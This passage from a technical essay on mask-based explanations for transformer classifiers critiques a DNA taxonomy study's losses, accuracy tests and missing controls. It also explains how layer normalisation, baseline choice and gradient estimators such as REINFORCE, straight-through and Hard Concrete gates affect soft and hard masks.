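| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
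| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Below the minimum, each extra token adds as much to the mean as it takes off the penalty, so hiding more tokens doesn't lower their sum. Above the maximum, each extra token adds the same amount to both. The penalty also favours sharp masks, whose values are close to 0 or 1. A mask of 0.75 at every token has the same mean as one that fully keeps three-quarters of the tokens and hides the rest, but its penalty is 0.40 instead of 0.25.

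The total variation loss keeps the mask in long pieces. In a sequence of 250 tokens, each switch between hidden and shown adds 1/250, or 0.004, to the loss. Three pieces in the middle of a sequence have six edges and add 0.024, whereas a mask that alternated at every token would add almost 1. A gradual slope from 0 to 1 adds the same amount as a sudden jump, so this loss does not blur the edges.

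Stalder and colleagues correctly note that a mask of 1s, which hides nothing, minimises both the classification loss and the entropy loss, and that only the area loss pushes the explainer to hide anything. The test of MaRC without its size penalty also suggests this. Berman and colleagues are right that the classification loss favours a mask that hides nothing, but wrong that the entropy loss favours one that hides everything. The entropy loss applies to the complement, which is blank when the mask shows everything.

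The weights may therefore matter a great deal, and equal weights are risky because the entropy loss is divided by C. With 1,878 genera, the entropy loss can vary by only 0.004, while the area terms can vary by more than 1. Training an explainer on genus alone with these formulas would optimize almost entirely for the area loss. It is unclear how much this affected the masks, because the study doesn't specify how the loss combines the three ranks.

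### Why mean pooling needed a second mask

The entropy loss also assumes that the classifier gives each class roughly equal probability when the input is blank. If it instead gave a blank sequence a high probability of being bacterial, a mask could keep all the evidence for "virus", leaving none in the complement, and still have a poor entropy loss. Stalder and colleagues found that their image classifiers gave relatively high scores to every class for a black image. In the DNA study, the classifier did not give roughly equal probabilities for a fully masked sequence, and Berman and colleagues traced the problem to mean pooling.

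This classifier averages the final vectors of all tokens, whereas BERT uses only the one at [CLS]. A token with a zero embedding still gets a final vector, because each layer can add learned constants and attention brings in information from visible tokens. In a fully masked sequence, 250 such vectors enter the average, and nothing guarantees that the average is neutral. Berman and colleagues solved this by multiplying the final vectors by the mask too:

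pooled vector = (1/n) × Σ mᵢ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the final vector at token i, and mᵢ is that token's mask value. If every mask value is 0, the pooled vector is 0, and the probabilities depend only on the constants in the classifier's last layer.

The repair makes the scores harder to interpret. A token can matter because other tokens draw on it through attention or because its own final vector goes into the average. These two effects can differ, as they did for [CLS] and [SEP] in the BERT sentiment classifier described earlier, but here a single score controls both. If a token gives useful context to its neighbours but its own final vector is unhelpful, the mask can't keep the context while removing the vector, and a reader can't tell which effect had more influence on the score.

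### What happened to accuracy

Berman and colleagues ran the classifier on the masked test sequences and on several variations. To invert a mask, they swapped what it showed and what it hid. To round it, they turned each value into 0 or 1. They also cut each sequence wherever its rounded mask switched between 0 and 1, ran the classifier on each piece separately, and averaged the results.

| What the classifier reads | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
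|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Soft mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Inverted soft mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Rounded mask | 76.42% | 52.60% | 40.86% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |
| Kept pieces, one at a time | 69.98% | 49.92% | 36.32% |
| Hidden pieces, one at a time | 47.13% | 31.68% | 9.58% |
| Chance, for comparison | 25% | 1.8% | 0.05% |

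At all three ranks, applying the soft mask lowers performance by less than two points, while inverting it lowers performance far more. Berman and colleagues conclude that the masks expose the relevant parts of a sequence and obscure the irrelevant ones. The masks are clearly not interchangeable with their complements, but much of the gap could have causes other than a good choice of tokens.

### The soft mask hides less than it seems to

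The average mask value is 0.73, and 67.28 per cent of the values are above 0.5. Berman and colleagues cite the second figure to show that the masks do not reach their accuracy by exposing everything. But a token with a value below 0.5 can still be partly exposed. Even if all the values above 0.5 were 1, the others would have to average about 0.17 to give the overall mean. If the higher values averaged 0.9, the lower ones would average 0.38.

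Rounding the mask raises about two-thirds of the tokens to full strength and sets the rest to zero. Superkingdom accuracy then falls from 98.39 to 76.42 per cent, and phylum accuracy falls by 43 points. The supposedly most important tokens are now more visible than before, so the loss probably comes from zeroing tokens that the soft mask had only dimmed. A transformer may still be able to use a dimmed token, in which case the 98.39 per cent was measured with nearly all of the sequence available.

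Accuracy may also have fallen because the classifier was not trained on long runs of zero embeddings, which could disrupt it even where the missing tokens were irrelevant. Testing the pieces separately avoids this problem, since each contains only real DNA, but accuracy on the kept pieces was even lower, at 69.98 per cent. However, those pieces are short, so each gives the classifier less information. Neither result shows how much accuracy the classifier would lose from missing a third of the sequence alone.

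Stalder and colleagues tested their image masks more strictly. They thresholded each mask at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the classifier's confidence over them. For photos containing a cat, the average probability of "cat" was 73 per cent without a mask, 61 per cent with the thresholded "cat" mask and 6 per cent with the "dog" mask. A "dog" mask should be nearly empty on most photos of cats, so the 6 per cent figure is weak evidence that the masks locate objects exactly, but it shows that they depend on the class. Berman and colleagues do not report a test using the mask for a wrong class.

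They also describe their masks as exposing only a small portion of most sequences. This seems to be based on the average length of one unbroken visible piece, which is 51 tokens, or about 20 per cent of the sequence. But the average sequence has 3.35 such pieces, which total about 172 tokens, or more than two-thirds of the sequence.

### Would a random mask do as well?

The rounded mask keeps twice as many tokens as its inverse, so the comparison between them is uneven. A random mask that kept two-thirds of a sequence would probably also outperform its inverse. Berman and colleagues report no results for random masks of the same size, so their results can't separate the effect of choosing good tokens from the effect of keeping more of them.

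The separate pieces have the same problem. The kept pieces average 51 tokens, and the hidden third of a sequence is split into about as many pieces, so each hidden piece is roughly half as long. This might partly explain why accuracy was 47 per cent on the hidden pieces and 70 per cent on the kept ones. On genus, though, the kept pieces scored nearly four times as high as the hidden ones, 36.32 against 9.58 per cent. It would be surprising if length explained all of that difference, but only a control could show whether it does.

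A fair control would keep the number and lengths of the pieces but move them to random positions in the same sequence. If these random masks also gave about 76 per cent on superkingdom, the explainer's choice of tokens would have added nothing at that rank. They might even do better, since the classifier may still work well when an arbitrary third of a sequence is missing.

Another control would be to exchange masks between sequences. Averaged over the test set, the mask values have one peak at the start of the sequence and two in the middle. Berman and colleagues suspected in the preprint that preprocessing was the cause, but in the journal version they say only that some parts are more consistently relevant. If the sequences start at arbitrary points in a genome, there is no obvious biological reason for token 125 to be more informative than token 90. The individual masks vary around the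 average, so position does not fully explain them. Applying the average mask to every sequence would show how much position explains.

The hidden tokens are also informative. With inverted masks, the classifier still scores 46.70 per cent on superkingdom, nearly twice the 25 per cent expected by chance. It scores more than fifteen times the chance level on phylum and about a hundred times the chance level on genus.

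This doesn't prove that the entropy loss failed, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If the classifier gave the correct superkingdom 26 per cent and the others slightly less, it would count as correct while being almost completely undecided. The study reports only accuracies, not the probabilities readers would need to tell whether the loss failed or to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

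### The true label and the classifier's own answer

Training uses the true label to pick the target mask. Stalder and colleagues chose the true label so that the explainer would also learn about objects the classifier had missed, and because using the classifier's predictions would require a threshold for deciding which classes counted as present. They warned that the explainer needs a classifier that performs very well on the training set. The DNA study had one class per rank, so it needed no threshold and could have used the classifier's top class.

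The choice of training labels matters most for genus, where the classifier's balanced accuracy is 71.67 per cent. When the classifier assigns a sequence to the wrong genus, a user may want to know which tokens led to the error. An explainer trained on true labels instead learns to find tokens that support the correct genus. The accuracy table has the same bias because it counts how often the classifier predicts the true label from the masked sequence, not how often it repeats its original prediction.

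The evidence on this point is mixed for the image explainer. In one photo without a bottle, it highlighted a region for "bottle", and the classifier gave "bottle" a probability above 60 per cent, so the explainer had picked up the classifier's mistake. In a few other photos, its strongest mask was for a class that the classifier did not rank first. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier, which would make it a poor explanation of this classifier.

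Berman and colleagues do not state which class's mask they applied to the test sequences. If they used the true class's mask, it may have given the classifier information about the correct class. Using the predicted class's mask would not require the label at test time, and the two choices could give very different results on genus classification.

### The comparison with LIME

The learned mask's clearest advantage in the study was speed. LIME took an average of 26 seconds per sequence and rank. At that rate, the 103,638 test sequences would take 31 days for one rank, or about three months for all three ranks run one after another. Training the explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and producing masks for the whole test set then took 20 minutes, or about 0.012 seconds per sequence.

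LIME is faster for a small number of sequences. The explainer starts to save time after about 720 sequences if a single training run covers all three ranks, or after about 2,200 for one rank. LIME's time also depends on how many masked copies it runs, which Berman and colleagues do not report, and it can run them in parallel.

The study offers much less evidence on quality. It shows LIME's output for one correctly classified sequence, at the phylum level, in three versions: all scores, only positive scores, and only scores above 0.5. The high-scoring tokens are scattered, and Berman and colleagues find the masks much easier to interpret. They don't report the classifier's accuracy on LIME's top tokens alone, so there is no evidence that the masks are more faithful. They left out SHAP because the available software was too difficult to use with this model.

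Scattered scores can also be correct, as they can be for text. The total variation loss pushes the explainer to highlight long pieces even if the classifier doesn't rely on them, while LIME has no such constraint. One example isn't enough to show which output is closer to what the classifier used.

### How new is the method?

The abstract states that no easily understood explanation methods currently exist for token inputs such as text. This overlooks several years of work on learned masks. The journal version discusses a few models that learn to select the relevant parts of a text, but it cites none of the methods in the table.

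| Method | Year | What it already did |
|---|---|---|
| *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* | 2020 | Trained a network to predict masks for a frozen BERT classifier |
| VMASK | 2020 | Multiplied word embeddings by learned values, in a classifier trained with them |
| Scrambler networks | 2022 | Trained a network to mask inputs to frozen DNA, RNA and protein models |
| MaRC | 2023 | Fitted a soft mask over embeddings, with a complement, to one text at a time |
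| Attributive Masking Learning | 2024 | Trained an explainer for frozen text classifiers, with a complement loss |
| Rationalized transformer predictor | 2024 | Produced a separate soft mask for each class |

Berman and colleagues make a narrower contribution. They carry over Stalder and colleagues' combination of losses to tokens, apply it to a classifier with three ranks and nearly two thousand genera, and identify the problem with mean pooling. The last point is useful to anyone who masks embeddings, because many classifiers use mean pooling.

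The closest predecessor also raises a doubt about the approach. Linder, La Fleur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks*, which appeared in January 2022, argue that fading and zero masks suit biological sequence models badly, because these models expect exact letters and predict poorly on anything else. Their Scrambler networks make a letter uncertain instead of faint. The network gives each position a score S, and the chance of drawing each letter there is

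softmax(log b + S × x)

where b holds the background frequencies of the letters and x is 1 for the original letter and 0 for the others. If all four letters are equally common, the original letter appears 25 per cent of the time at S = 0, 48 per cent at S = 1 and 95 per cent at S = 4. The frozen model reads sequences drawn this way, so every input consists of real letters.

In Linder and colleagues' test on pairs of binding proteins, this kind of masking consistently beat the alternatives they tried. But their models take letters directly as 0s and 1s, while the Nucleotide Transformer uses embeddings of six-letter groups, and fading may harm it less. A simple way to check would be to fill the hidden part of Berman and colleagues' sequences with random letters.

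Linder and colleagues also found a drawback to favoring unbroken pieces. When they trained a Scrambler to destroy a model's prediction about RNA processing, it did more damage without a smoothing filter than with one. Without the filter, it changed scattered Ts and mostly ignored the longer patterns that biologists know to be relevant. The smoother masks made more biological sense but revealed less about what could disrupt the model's prediction.

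Linder and colleagues also checked the explanations against a known answer, using a model that predicts how efficiently cells translate RNA into protein. A start signal followed by a stop signal ahead of the main coding region usually reduces translation. They built sequences with one, two or four overlapping pairs of these signals and measured how well each method found them. Nearly all methods succeeded with one pair, but with more pairs the signals hid one another's effects, as "superb" and "excellent" do under occlusion, and Scramblers often did considerably better than the other methods.

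Nobody knows the full set of patterns that distinguish 1,878 genera, so a taxonomic classifier has no such answer key. Researchers could create a partial key by inserting an artificial marker into the training sequences of a few genera and confirming that the classifier relies on it. They could then check whether the explainer's masks keep the marker.

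## What does a partly hidden token mean to a transformer?

*What You Read is What You Classify* justifies its soft masks by arguing that multiplying the embedding of "apple" by 0.25 reduces the word's influence but keeps the embedding's direction, so the classifier still processes it as "apple" and not as "orange". Whether the influence falls depends on the classifier's next step, which in many transformers removes differences in vector length.

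### Why normalisation cancels scaling

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a vector's numbers and divides by their spread:

LN(x) = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here σ² is the variance of the numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, using the same factors and constants for every token.

The vector (1, 2, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.816, so normalizing it gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Multiplying the original vector by a mask value of 0.25 gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.75), which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.204. Normalizing this vector also gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

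In general, a mask value c changes the mean to cμ and the variance to c²σ². Dividing top and bottom by c gives

LN(cx) = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε/c²)

The mask value now appears only next to ε, so shrinking an embedding to a quarter of its size has the same effect as leaving it unchanged and making ε sixteen times larger.

RMS normalisation, which the Llama models use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its numbers without subtracting the mean. It also cancels scaling, so both example vectors become (0.46, 0.93, 1.39).

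The size of ε determines how small a mask value must be to have any effect. BERT uses 10⁻¹², while PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁵. The table gives the length of the normalised vector as a share of its maximum, assuming an embedding whose numbers have a spread of 0.05.

| Mask value | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 96.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 15.6% | 100% |
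| 0.001 | 1.6% | 99.98% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

With the smaller ε, the normalisation's output effectively jumps when a token's mask value reaches exactly zero. A token masked to 0.001 is still almost intact after normalisation, but at 0 only the layer's learned constants remain.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline misses most of this jump, because it samples slopes at evenly spaced points and nearly all of the change happens before the first one. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that, for any fixed number of points, the estimated attribution through layer normalisation approaches zero as ε does. With ε at 10⁻¹² and the spread assumed above, 300 points would capture about 0.004 per cent of the change.

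### Following a shrunken token through one block

Many transformers normalise at the start of each block:

h = x + Attention(LN(x))

output = h + FeedForward(LN(h))

The x at the start of the first line is the skip connection, which carries the token's vector past the attention step without normalising it. Suppose a mask multiplies the vector for "not" by 0.1 in the text "not good".

1. Normalisation restores "not" to nearly full length.
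2. Its query, key and value are therefore nearly the same as without a mask. "Good" attends to "not" as strongly as before and receives the same information from it.
3. At the position of "not", the skip connection adds the word's embedding to the attention output at a tenth of its usual length.
4. The second normalisation rescales this sum. Scaling no longer cancels, because only one part of the sum has shrunk.

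The mask has weakened "not" only at its own position. Later layers will have less information about the word there, but the vector at "good" already contains the information that the first layer added from "not".

How much the skip connection matters depends on the relative lengths of the embedding and the attention output. If the attention output is as long as the unmasked embedding and at right angles to it, the cosine between their sum and the embedding falls from 0.71 to 0.10 when the mask value drops to 0.1. If the attention output is three times as long, the cosine is only 0.32 before masking, so masking can lower it by less.

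*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found the second pattern in models that learned a geometry task from inputs at varying scales. Blocks with only normalisation and attention easily became insensitive to scale. In full transformers, the skip connection reintroduced scale, and the trained models compensated with attention outputs longer than the vectors on the skip connection. Unlike classifying DNA or film reviews, the geometry task rewarded insensitivity to scale, so the lengths in an ordinary classifier would need measuring.

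### What small mask values let through

A mask of 0.1 at every token has a mean of 0.1, so it gets the same size penalty as a mask that completely hides nine-tenths of the text, even though it hides almost nothing from the first layer's attention.

For this reason, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* counts any mask value above zero as a leak of information. It scores each token by the probability that the token's mask value is not exactly zero, so mask values must be able to reach zero. A sigmoid, the usual last step of an explainer, approaches zero but never reaches it. In the DNA study, the lower mask values were spread over a wide range, and most did not reach zero.

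Scaling an embedding would matter again if random noise were added to it. If the noise had the same spread as the unscaled embedding's values, a token scaled to 0.1 would be a tenth as strong as the noise, and normalisation would enlarge both together. *Observable Propagation* (2023) shows more generally that the gradient of layer normalisation is zero along the input's own direction and inversely proportional to the input's length in perpendicular directions. A small perpendicular change therefore has about ten times as much effect on a token scaled to 0.1 as on the full token.

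### The gradient on the mask value

Through the first normalisation, the slope with respect to a mask value c is

d LN(cx)/dc = (LN(cx)/c) × ε / (c²σ² + ε)

Without normalisation, the slope of cx with respect to c would be x for every c. With normalisation, the last factor removes nearly all of that slope. At c = 0.5, with the spread assumed earlier, the factor is 0.016 for ε = 10⁻⁵ and less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ for ε = 10⁻¹². *XAI for Transformers* (2022) derives the same factor for input-times-gradient, in the form 1 − variance/(ε + variance), and points out that attribution scores lose most of their total at this step when ε is small.

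Training can then give a low score to a word that the classifier needs. In an extreme case, a classifier combines "not" and "good" in the first layer's attention and afterwards uses only the vector at "good". Lowering the mask value of "not" from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change the prediction, so the classification loss has no gradient to offset the size penalty. The penalty keeps lowering the value, and "not" gets a low score even though removing it entirely would reverse the prediction.

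Real classifiers have more layers and use the vector at "not" again, so some slope remains. This slope reflects the word's influence through the skip connection but misses most of its influence on other tokens in the first layer.

### Where the mask and the position vectors enter

BERT normalises the sum of the word, position and segment vectors before its first block. If the mask shrinks only the word's embedding, the other two vectors keep their length and the sum points more in their direction. The table reuses the embedding (1, 2, 3) with an invented position vector, (0.5, −1, 0.5), and with ε negligible.

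| Mask value | Embedding alone, normalised | Embedding plus position, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−0.46, −0.93, 1.39) |
| 0.25 | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.34, −1.36, 1.02) |
| 0.01 | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.69, −1.41, 0.72) |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.71, −1.41, 0.71) |

With the position vector, the word fades smoothly as the mask value falls and doesn't jump at zero, where only the position remains. The apple picture is roughly right here, although the word's influence doesn't fall in proportion to the mask value. If the position vector were short, the word would stay dominant down to lower mask values.

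This works only if the mask acts before the addition. If the mask multiplies the whole sum, normalisation cancels its effect. In BERT the skip connection starts after that first normalisation, so the token's own path would not be weaker either.

Other models encode position without adding a vector. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* describes another design, DNABERT-2, which resembles BERT but adjusts attention scores according to the distance between tokens. With either method, no position vector remains when a mask scales the token's embedding to zero.

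A mask applied after the normalisation does shrink a token's value vector, and so reduces the information that other tokens receive from it. But it also shrinks the key, which pulls the attention score towards zero whether the score is positive or negative. A mask value of 0.25 lowers a score of 2 to 0.5, as intended, but raises a score of −4 to −1, which makes the token's exponentiated score in the softmax about 20 times larger. Masking only the value vectors would avoid this.

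| Where the mask acts | Token's effect on first-layer attention | Token's own path |
|---|---|---|
| On the embedding, in a model that normalises first and adds no position vector | Nearly unchanged | Weaker |
| On BERT's word embedding, before the position vector | Weaker | Weaker |
| On BERT's whole sum, before normalisation | Nearly unchanged | Nearly unchanged |
| After normalisation | Smaller values, altered attention weights | Weaker |

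### Which case is the Nucleotide Transformer?

*Nucleotide Transformer* (2025) describes blocks that normalise their input before attention, then add the attention output to the unnormalised input. The first-generation models add a learned position vector to each embedding, while the second-generation models use rotary encoding, as *Are genomic language models all you need?* also notes.

Berman and colleagues don't say which generation they used. Their stated input limit of 1,000 tokens matches the first generation (the second accepts 2,048). But only the second generation has a 50-million-parameter model, and the smallest model in the first has 500 million. The parameter count is better evidence because someone could easily copy the wrong limit from the paper. The second generation's 100-million-parameter model also sets ε to 10⁻¹² and has no extra normalisation before its first block.

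If the 50-million-parameter model shares these settings, it belongs in the first row of the table. Soft masks would then barely change the first layer's attention and would weaken only the skip connection.

Normalisation doesn't cancel the second mask in the DNA study, which scales the final vectors, because only averaging and a linear layer follow it. A final vector masked at 0.25 contributes a quarter as much to the average. Much of the soft mask's effect may therefore come from choosing which final vectors to count, and each of those vectors already contains information from the whole sequence.

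The jump at zero may also help explain why accuracy fell so far when Berman and colleagues rounded their masks. Tokens with low mask values would have passed nearly all their information through the first layer, and rounding those values to zero removed all of it. This is an inference from the architecture, not a result of the study. Rounding also changed the skip connections and the weights in the final average, either of which could have lowered accuracy. To separate these causes, one could replace the zeros in the first rounded mask with 0.01 and leave the second mask unchanged. If accuracy recovered, the jump would be the main cause.

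### Blending towards a vector that is not zero

Most of the trouble disappears if the mask mixes in a baseline b instead of only shrinking the token. After normalisation, only the ratio of the two ingredients matters:

cx + (1 − c)b has the same direction as x + ((1 − c)/c) × b

At c = 0.9, the mix contains 0.11 parts of baseline to one part of token. At 0.5 it contains one part of baseline, and at 0.1 it contains nine. With the baseline b = (3, 1, 2), the token vector (1, 2, 3) normalises to (−1.22, 0, 1.22) at c = 1, to (0, −1.22, 1.22) at 0.5 and to (0.93, −1.39, 0.46) at 0.25. The token's share of the mix shrinks gradually as c falls, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. If b is zero, the mix is just the token scaled by c, and normalisation cancels the scaling.

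The same mask value can still hide different amounts of different tokens. The token's embedding and the baseline contribute equally at c = 0.2 if the baseline is a quarter as long as the embedding, and at c = 0.5 if they are the same length. A mask value of 0.3 could therefore leave one token mostly visible and another mostly hidden.

### Four baselines for soft masks

| Baseline | As the mask value falls | What the classifier usually learned about it |
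|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Only the length changes | Nothing |
| [MASK] embedding | The vector turns towards [MASK] | To predict the missing token from its context |
| Padding embedding | The vector turns towards padding, unless that embedding is zero | Little, if attention skipped padding |
| Learned vector | The vector turns towards one trained along with the mask | Nothing |

The main advantage of a zero vector is that it needs no special token. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* argues that multiplying by zero assumes the zero vector carries no information, which may not be true of a given network. A zeroed token still has a key and takes a share of attention. However, the ESM protein models have a training option that puts zeros in place of [MASK], which would teach a model to treat zero as a missing token. The 100-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer has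 this option switched off.

For BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, Barkan and colleagues report that [MASK] worked better than padding, deletion or random tokens, though they give no figures for the comparison. [MASK] is the natural choice for models pretrained with it. But BERT's pretraining replaces only about 12 per cent of tokens with [MASK], so a text with most of its tokens masked is still unlike the inputs used in pretraining. [MASK] also does more than remove a token, because it leads the network to infer the missing token from its neighbours.

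The Nucleotide Transformer was trained with a [MASK] token in the same way. Berman and colleagues rejected mask tokens partly because some models lack them and partly because all-or-nothing replacement would block gradients. Neither objection applies to blending each embedding with the [MASK] embedding in this model.

Brinner and Zarrieß chose padding, arguing that a model learns it is uninformative because training adds it to texts regardless of their content or label. This argument holds only if the classifier attended to padding during training. Standard BERT software blocks attention to padding, and a model trained that way has had little chance to learn what a padding embedding in the middle of a sentence means. Some software also keeps the padding embedding at zero, in which case blending a token's embedding towards padding is the same as scaling it towards zero.

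Learning the baseline vector avoids having to guess one. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* trains one baseline along with its gates, and separate baselines for the vectors inside each layer. But training selects whatever vector helps preserve the predictions, and that vector may not be neutral. One way to check is to replace every token in a text with the learned vector and see whether the classifier favours a class.

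### Points that match no token

The embeddings of a vocabulary are a finite set of points, and a blend almost always falls between them. Geometry somewhat supports the idea that partly hiding the token "apple" doesn't turn it into "orange". If three embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the midpoint between two of them is 0.71 from each and 1.22 from the third, so the blend is closer to the two tokens it combines than to the unrelated one. Real embeddings are less regular, and those of related words can be much closer together.

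An embedding close to a token's doesn't guarantee a similar output, though. Training uses only real tokens, so the class probabilities need not change steadily along the line between two token embeddings. A blend of "funny" and [MASK] could in principle make "negative" more likely than either token does.

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, raises the same concern about integrated gradients, whose straight path also runs between embeddings. The notes describe a variant whose path bends to stay closer to real words. It did better than the standard method on sentiment and question answering, which suggests that the points between embeddings can distort attributions, but the result doesn't show how a classifier responds at any of those points.

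MaRC provides another indirect test, because Brinner and Zarrieß trained its masks on blended embeddings but scored them by replacing whole words with padding tokens, at 19 cut-offs from 5 to 95 per cent of the text. Its good sufficiency score on film reviews shows that word rankings learned from blended embeddings can still hold when whole words are replaced. The soft-mask accuracy in the DNA study is weaker evidence on this point, because the first normalisation would have moved most of the shrunken embeddings to the same place as the full-size ones.

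## How can a mask switch tokens fully off and still be trained?

A soft mask can perform well throughout training without ever fully removing a token, then fail when its values are rounded to 0 or 1, as happened in the DNA study. Hiding tokens completely during training would let the mask adapt to real removals, but a hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient to train on.

### Why a threshold blocks the gradient

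Suppose each token has a trainable number w and a gate that is 1 if w is above zero and 0 otherwise. At w = 0.3, a small change to w leaves the gate at 1, so the classifier's input and the loss stay the same. The slope of the loss with respect to w is therefore zero. The same is true at every other value of w except the threshold, where the gate jumps and its slope is undefined.

The usual way out is to make the gate random. The token stays with probability π = sigmoid(w), so every draw still gives a 0 or a 1, but the average loss over many draws changes smoothly with w. For one token, where L(1) is the loss with the token visible and L(0) the loss with it hidden:

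average loss = π L(1) + (1 − π) L(0)

slope with respect to w = π(1 − π) × (L(1) − L(0))

The "funny film" classifier from earlier gives "positive" log-odds of 2 with "funny" and 0 without it, so the loss −log p is 0.127 with the word and 0.693 without. At π = 0.5 the slope is 0.25 × (0.127 − 0.693) = −0.142, so gradient descent raises π, which makes the gate more likely to be open.

With n tokens, the exact average covers 2ⁿ masks, so training has to estimate its slope from a few random ones. There are several ways to do this.

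### REINFORCE

Score-function estimation, better known as REINFORCE, uses only the loss of each draw, which it multiplies by the slope of the draw's log-probability. For this gate, that slope is z − π, where z is the 0 or 1 drawn. Subtracting a reference loss, such as the recent average, doesn't change the expected result. The table compares this method with the straight-through method, described below, for "funny" at π = 0.5.

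| Draw | Loss | REINFORCE | REINFORCE minus a reference loss of 0.41 | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Funny" visible | 0.127 | +0.063 | −0.142 | −0.060 |
| "Funny" hidden | 0.693 | −0.347 | −0.142 | −0.250 |
| Average | | −0.142 | −0.142 | −0.155 |

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average, but without the reference loss, half of its steps go the wrong way. The reference loss removes all the noise here because there is only one gate. In a longer text, all the gates share the same loss. If a draw shows both "funny" and "film" and the loss is low because of "funny", the update makes "film" more likely to be shown too. Only averaging over many draws corrects this. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) note in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* that reducing the variance requires auxiliary models or several evaluations of the network.

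REINFORCE has the practical advantage of needing no gradients from the classifier. Someone who can only send texts to a commercial model and read its probabilities could still train a mask this way.

### Straight-through gradients

The straight-through estimator runs the classifier with the hard gate but computes gradients as if the gate were a smooth function. Geoffrey Hinton proposed it in a 2012 lecture, according to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). The simplest version treats the threshold as the identity during backpropagation, with a slope of 1. Another version multiplies the gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, as in the table above, but the 2013 paper's experiments gave better results without that factor.

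*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the term also covers two ideas. Some papers replace the threshold's derivative with a constant. Others start from a random gate and approximate the difference between its two outcomes with a straight line. The second idea explains the error in the table. The loss curves between "hidden" and "visible", so extending the slope at either end gives the wrong difference, and the average slope is 9 per cent too steep.

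This estimate varies less between draws than plain REINFORCE does. According to the 2013 paper, its sign is guaranteed to be right only for a single layer of random units, not through further hidden layers. *MuProp* (2015) describes the method as biased but low in variance, and reports that its own unbiased estimator did significantly better on certain tasks.

In a transformer, the error can be far larger than 9 per cent. One example is a model that normalises first and adds no position vector, used with a zero baseline, ε at 10⁻¹² and the embedding spread of 0.05 assumed earlier. The first normalisation has almost no slope at a gate value of 1, but at 0 its slope is 50,000 times the actual change in its output between a hidden and a visible token. Blending towards a non-zero baseline avoids this particular problem.

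### Concrete sampling

Concrete sampling moves the randomness out of the gate. It draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

Here log α is the trainable location, which takes the place of w, and β is the temperature. For a fixed u, the gate s is a smooth function of log α, so ordinary backpropagation works. For choices among more than two options, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and a softmax replaces the sigmoid, which is why the method is also called Gumbel-softmax. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* notes that a 2018 explainer by Chen, Song and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax to select a fixed number of words.

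A lower temperature pushes s closer to 0 or 1, but it can make the slope too small for training. With log α = 0 and u = 0.2, a temperature of 2/3 gives s = 0.11 and a slope of 0.15. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 gives s ≈ 0.000001, which nearly removes the token, but the slope falls to about 0.00001.

The value of s never reaches zero, however low the temperature, so some of the token can leak through. One fix is to combine concrete sampling with the straight-through trick. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) does this in simulations where the model must pick one reaction at each step. The method uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the soft sample's gradient in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is again biased, although the paper reports that it was effective in its applications.

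### The Hard Concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues designed a gate that reaches exactly 0 and 1 without a false derivative. They wanted to prune weights from networks, not to explain predictions. The Hard Concrete gate takes the concrete sample s, stretches it beyond the interval from 0 to 1, and cuts off whatever sticks out:

z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The stretch limits γ and ζ lie just below 0 and just above 1. With γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1, log α = 0 and β = 2/3, four draws give:

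| u | s | After stretching | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | −0.086 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

For these settings, the probability that the gate is nonzero is sigmoid(−⅔ × log(0.1/1.1)) = sigmoid(1.60), or about 83 per cent. The gate is exactly 0 in 17 per cent of draws, exactly 1 in 17 per cent, and between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66 per cent.

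The formula also makes it possible to train with a penalty on the number of visible tokens. The count itself has no slope because each token is either visible or not, but summing P(z ≠ 0) over all tokens gives the expected count, which changes smoothly with log α. A gate of 0.03 therefore counts as much as a gate of 1, whereas it would add very little to a penalty on the mean mask value.

A draw cut off at 0 or 1 passes no gradient from the classifier, because a small change to log α doesn't move it. In the example, a third of the draws are cut off. The classifier's gradient comes through the other two-thirds, which have fractional gates, so a Hard Concrete mask still trains partly on blended embeddings.

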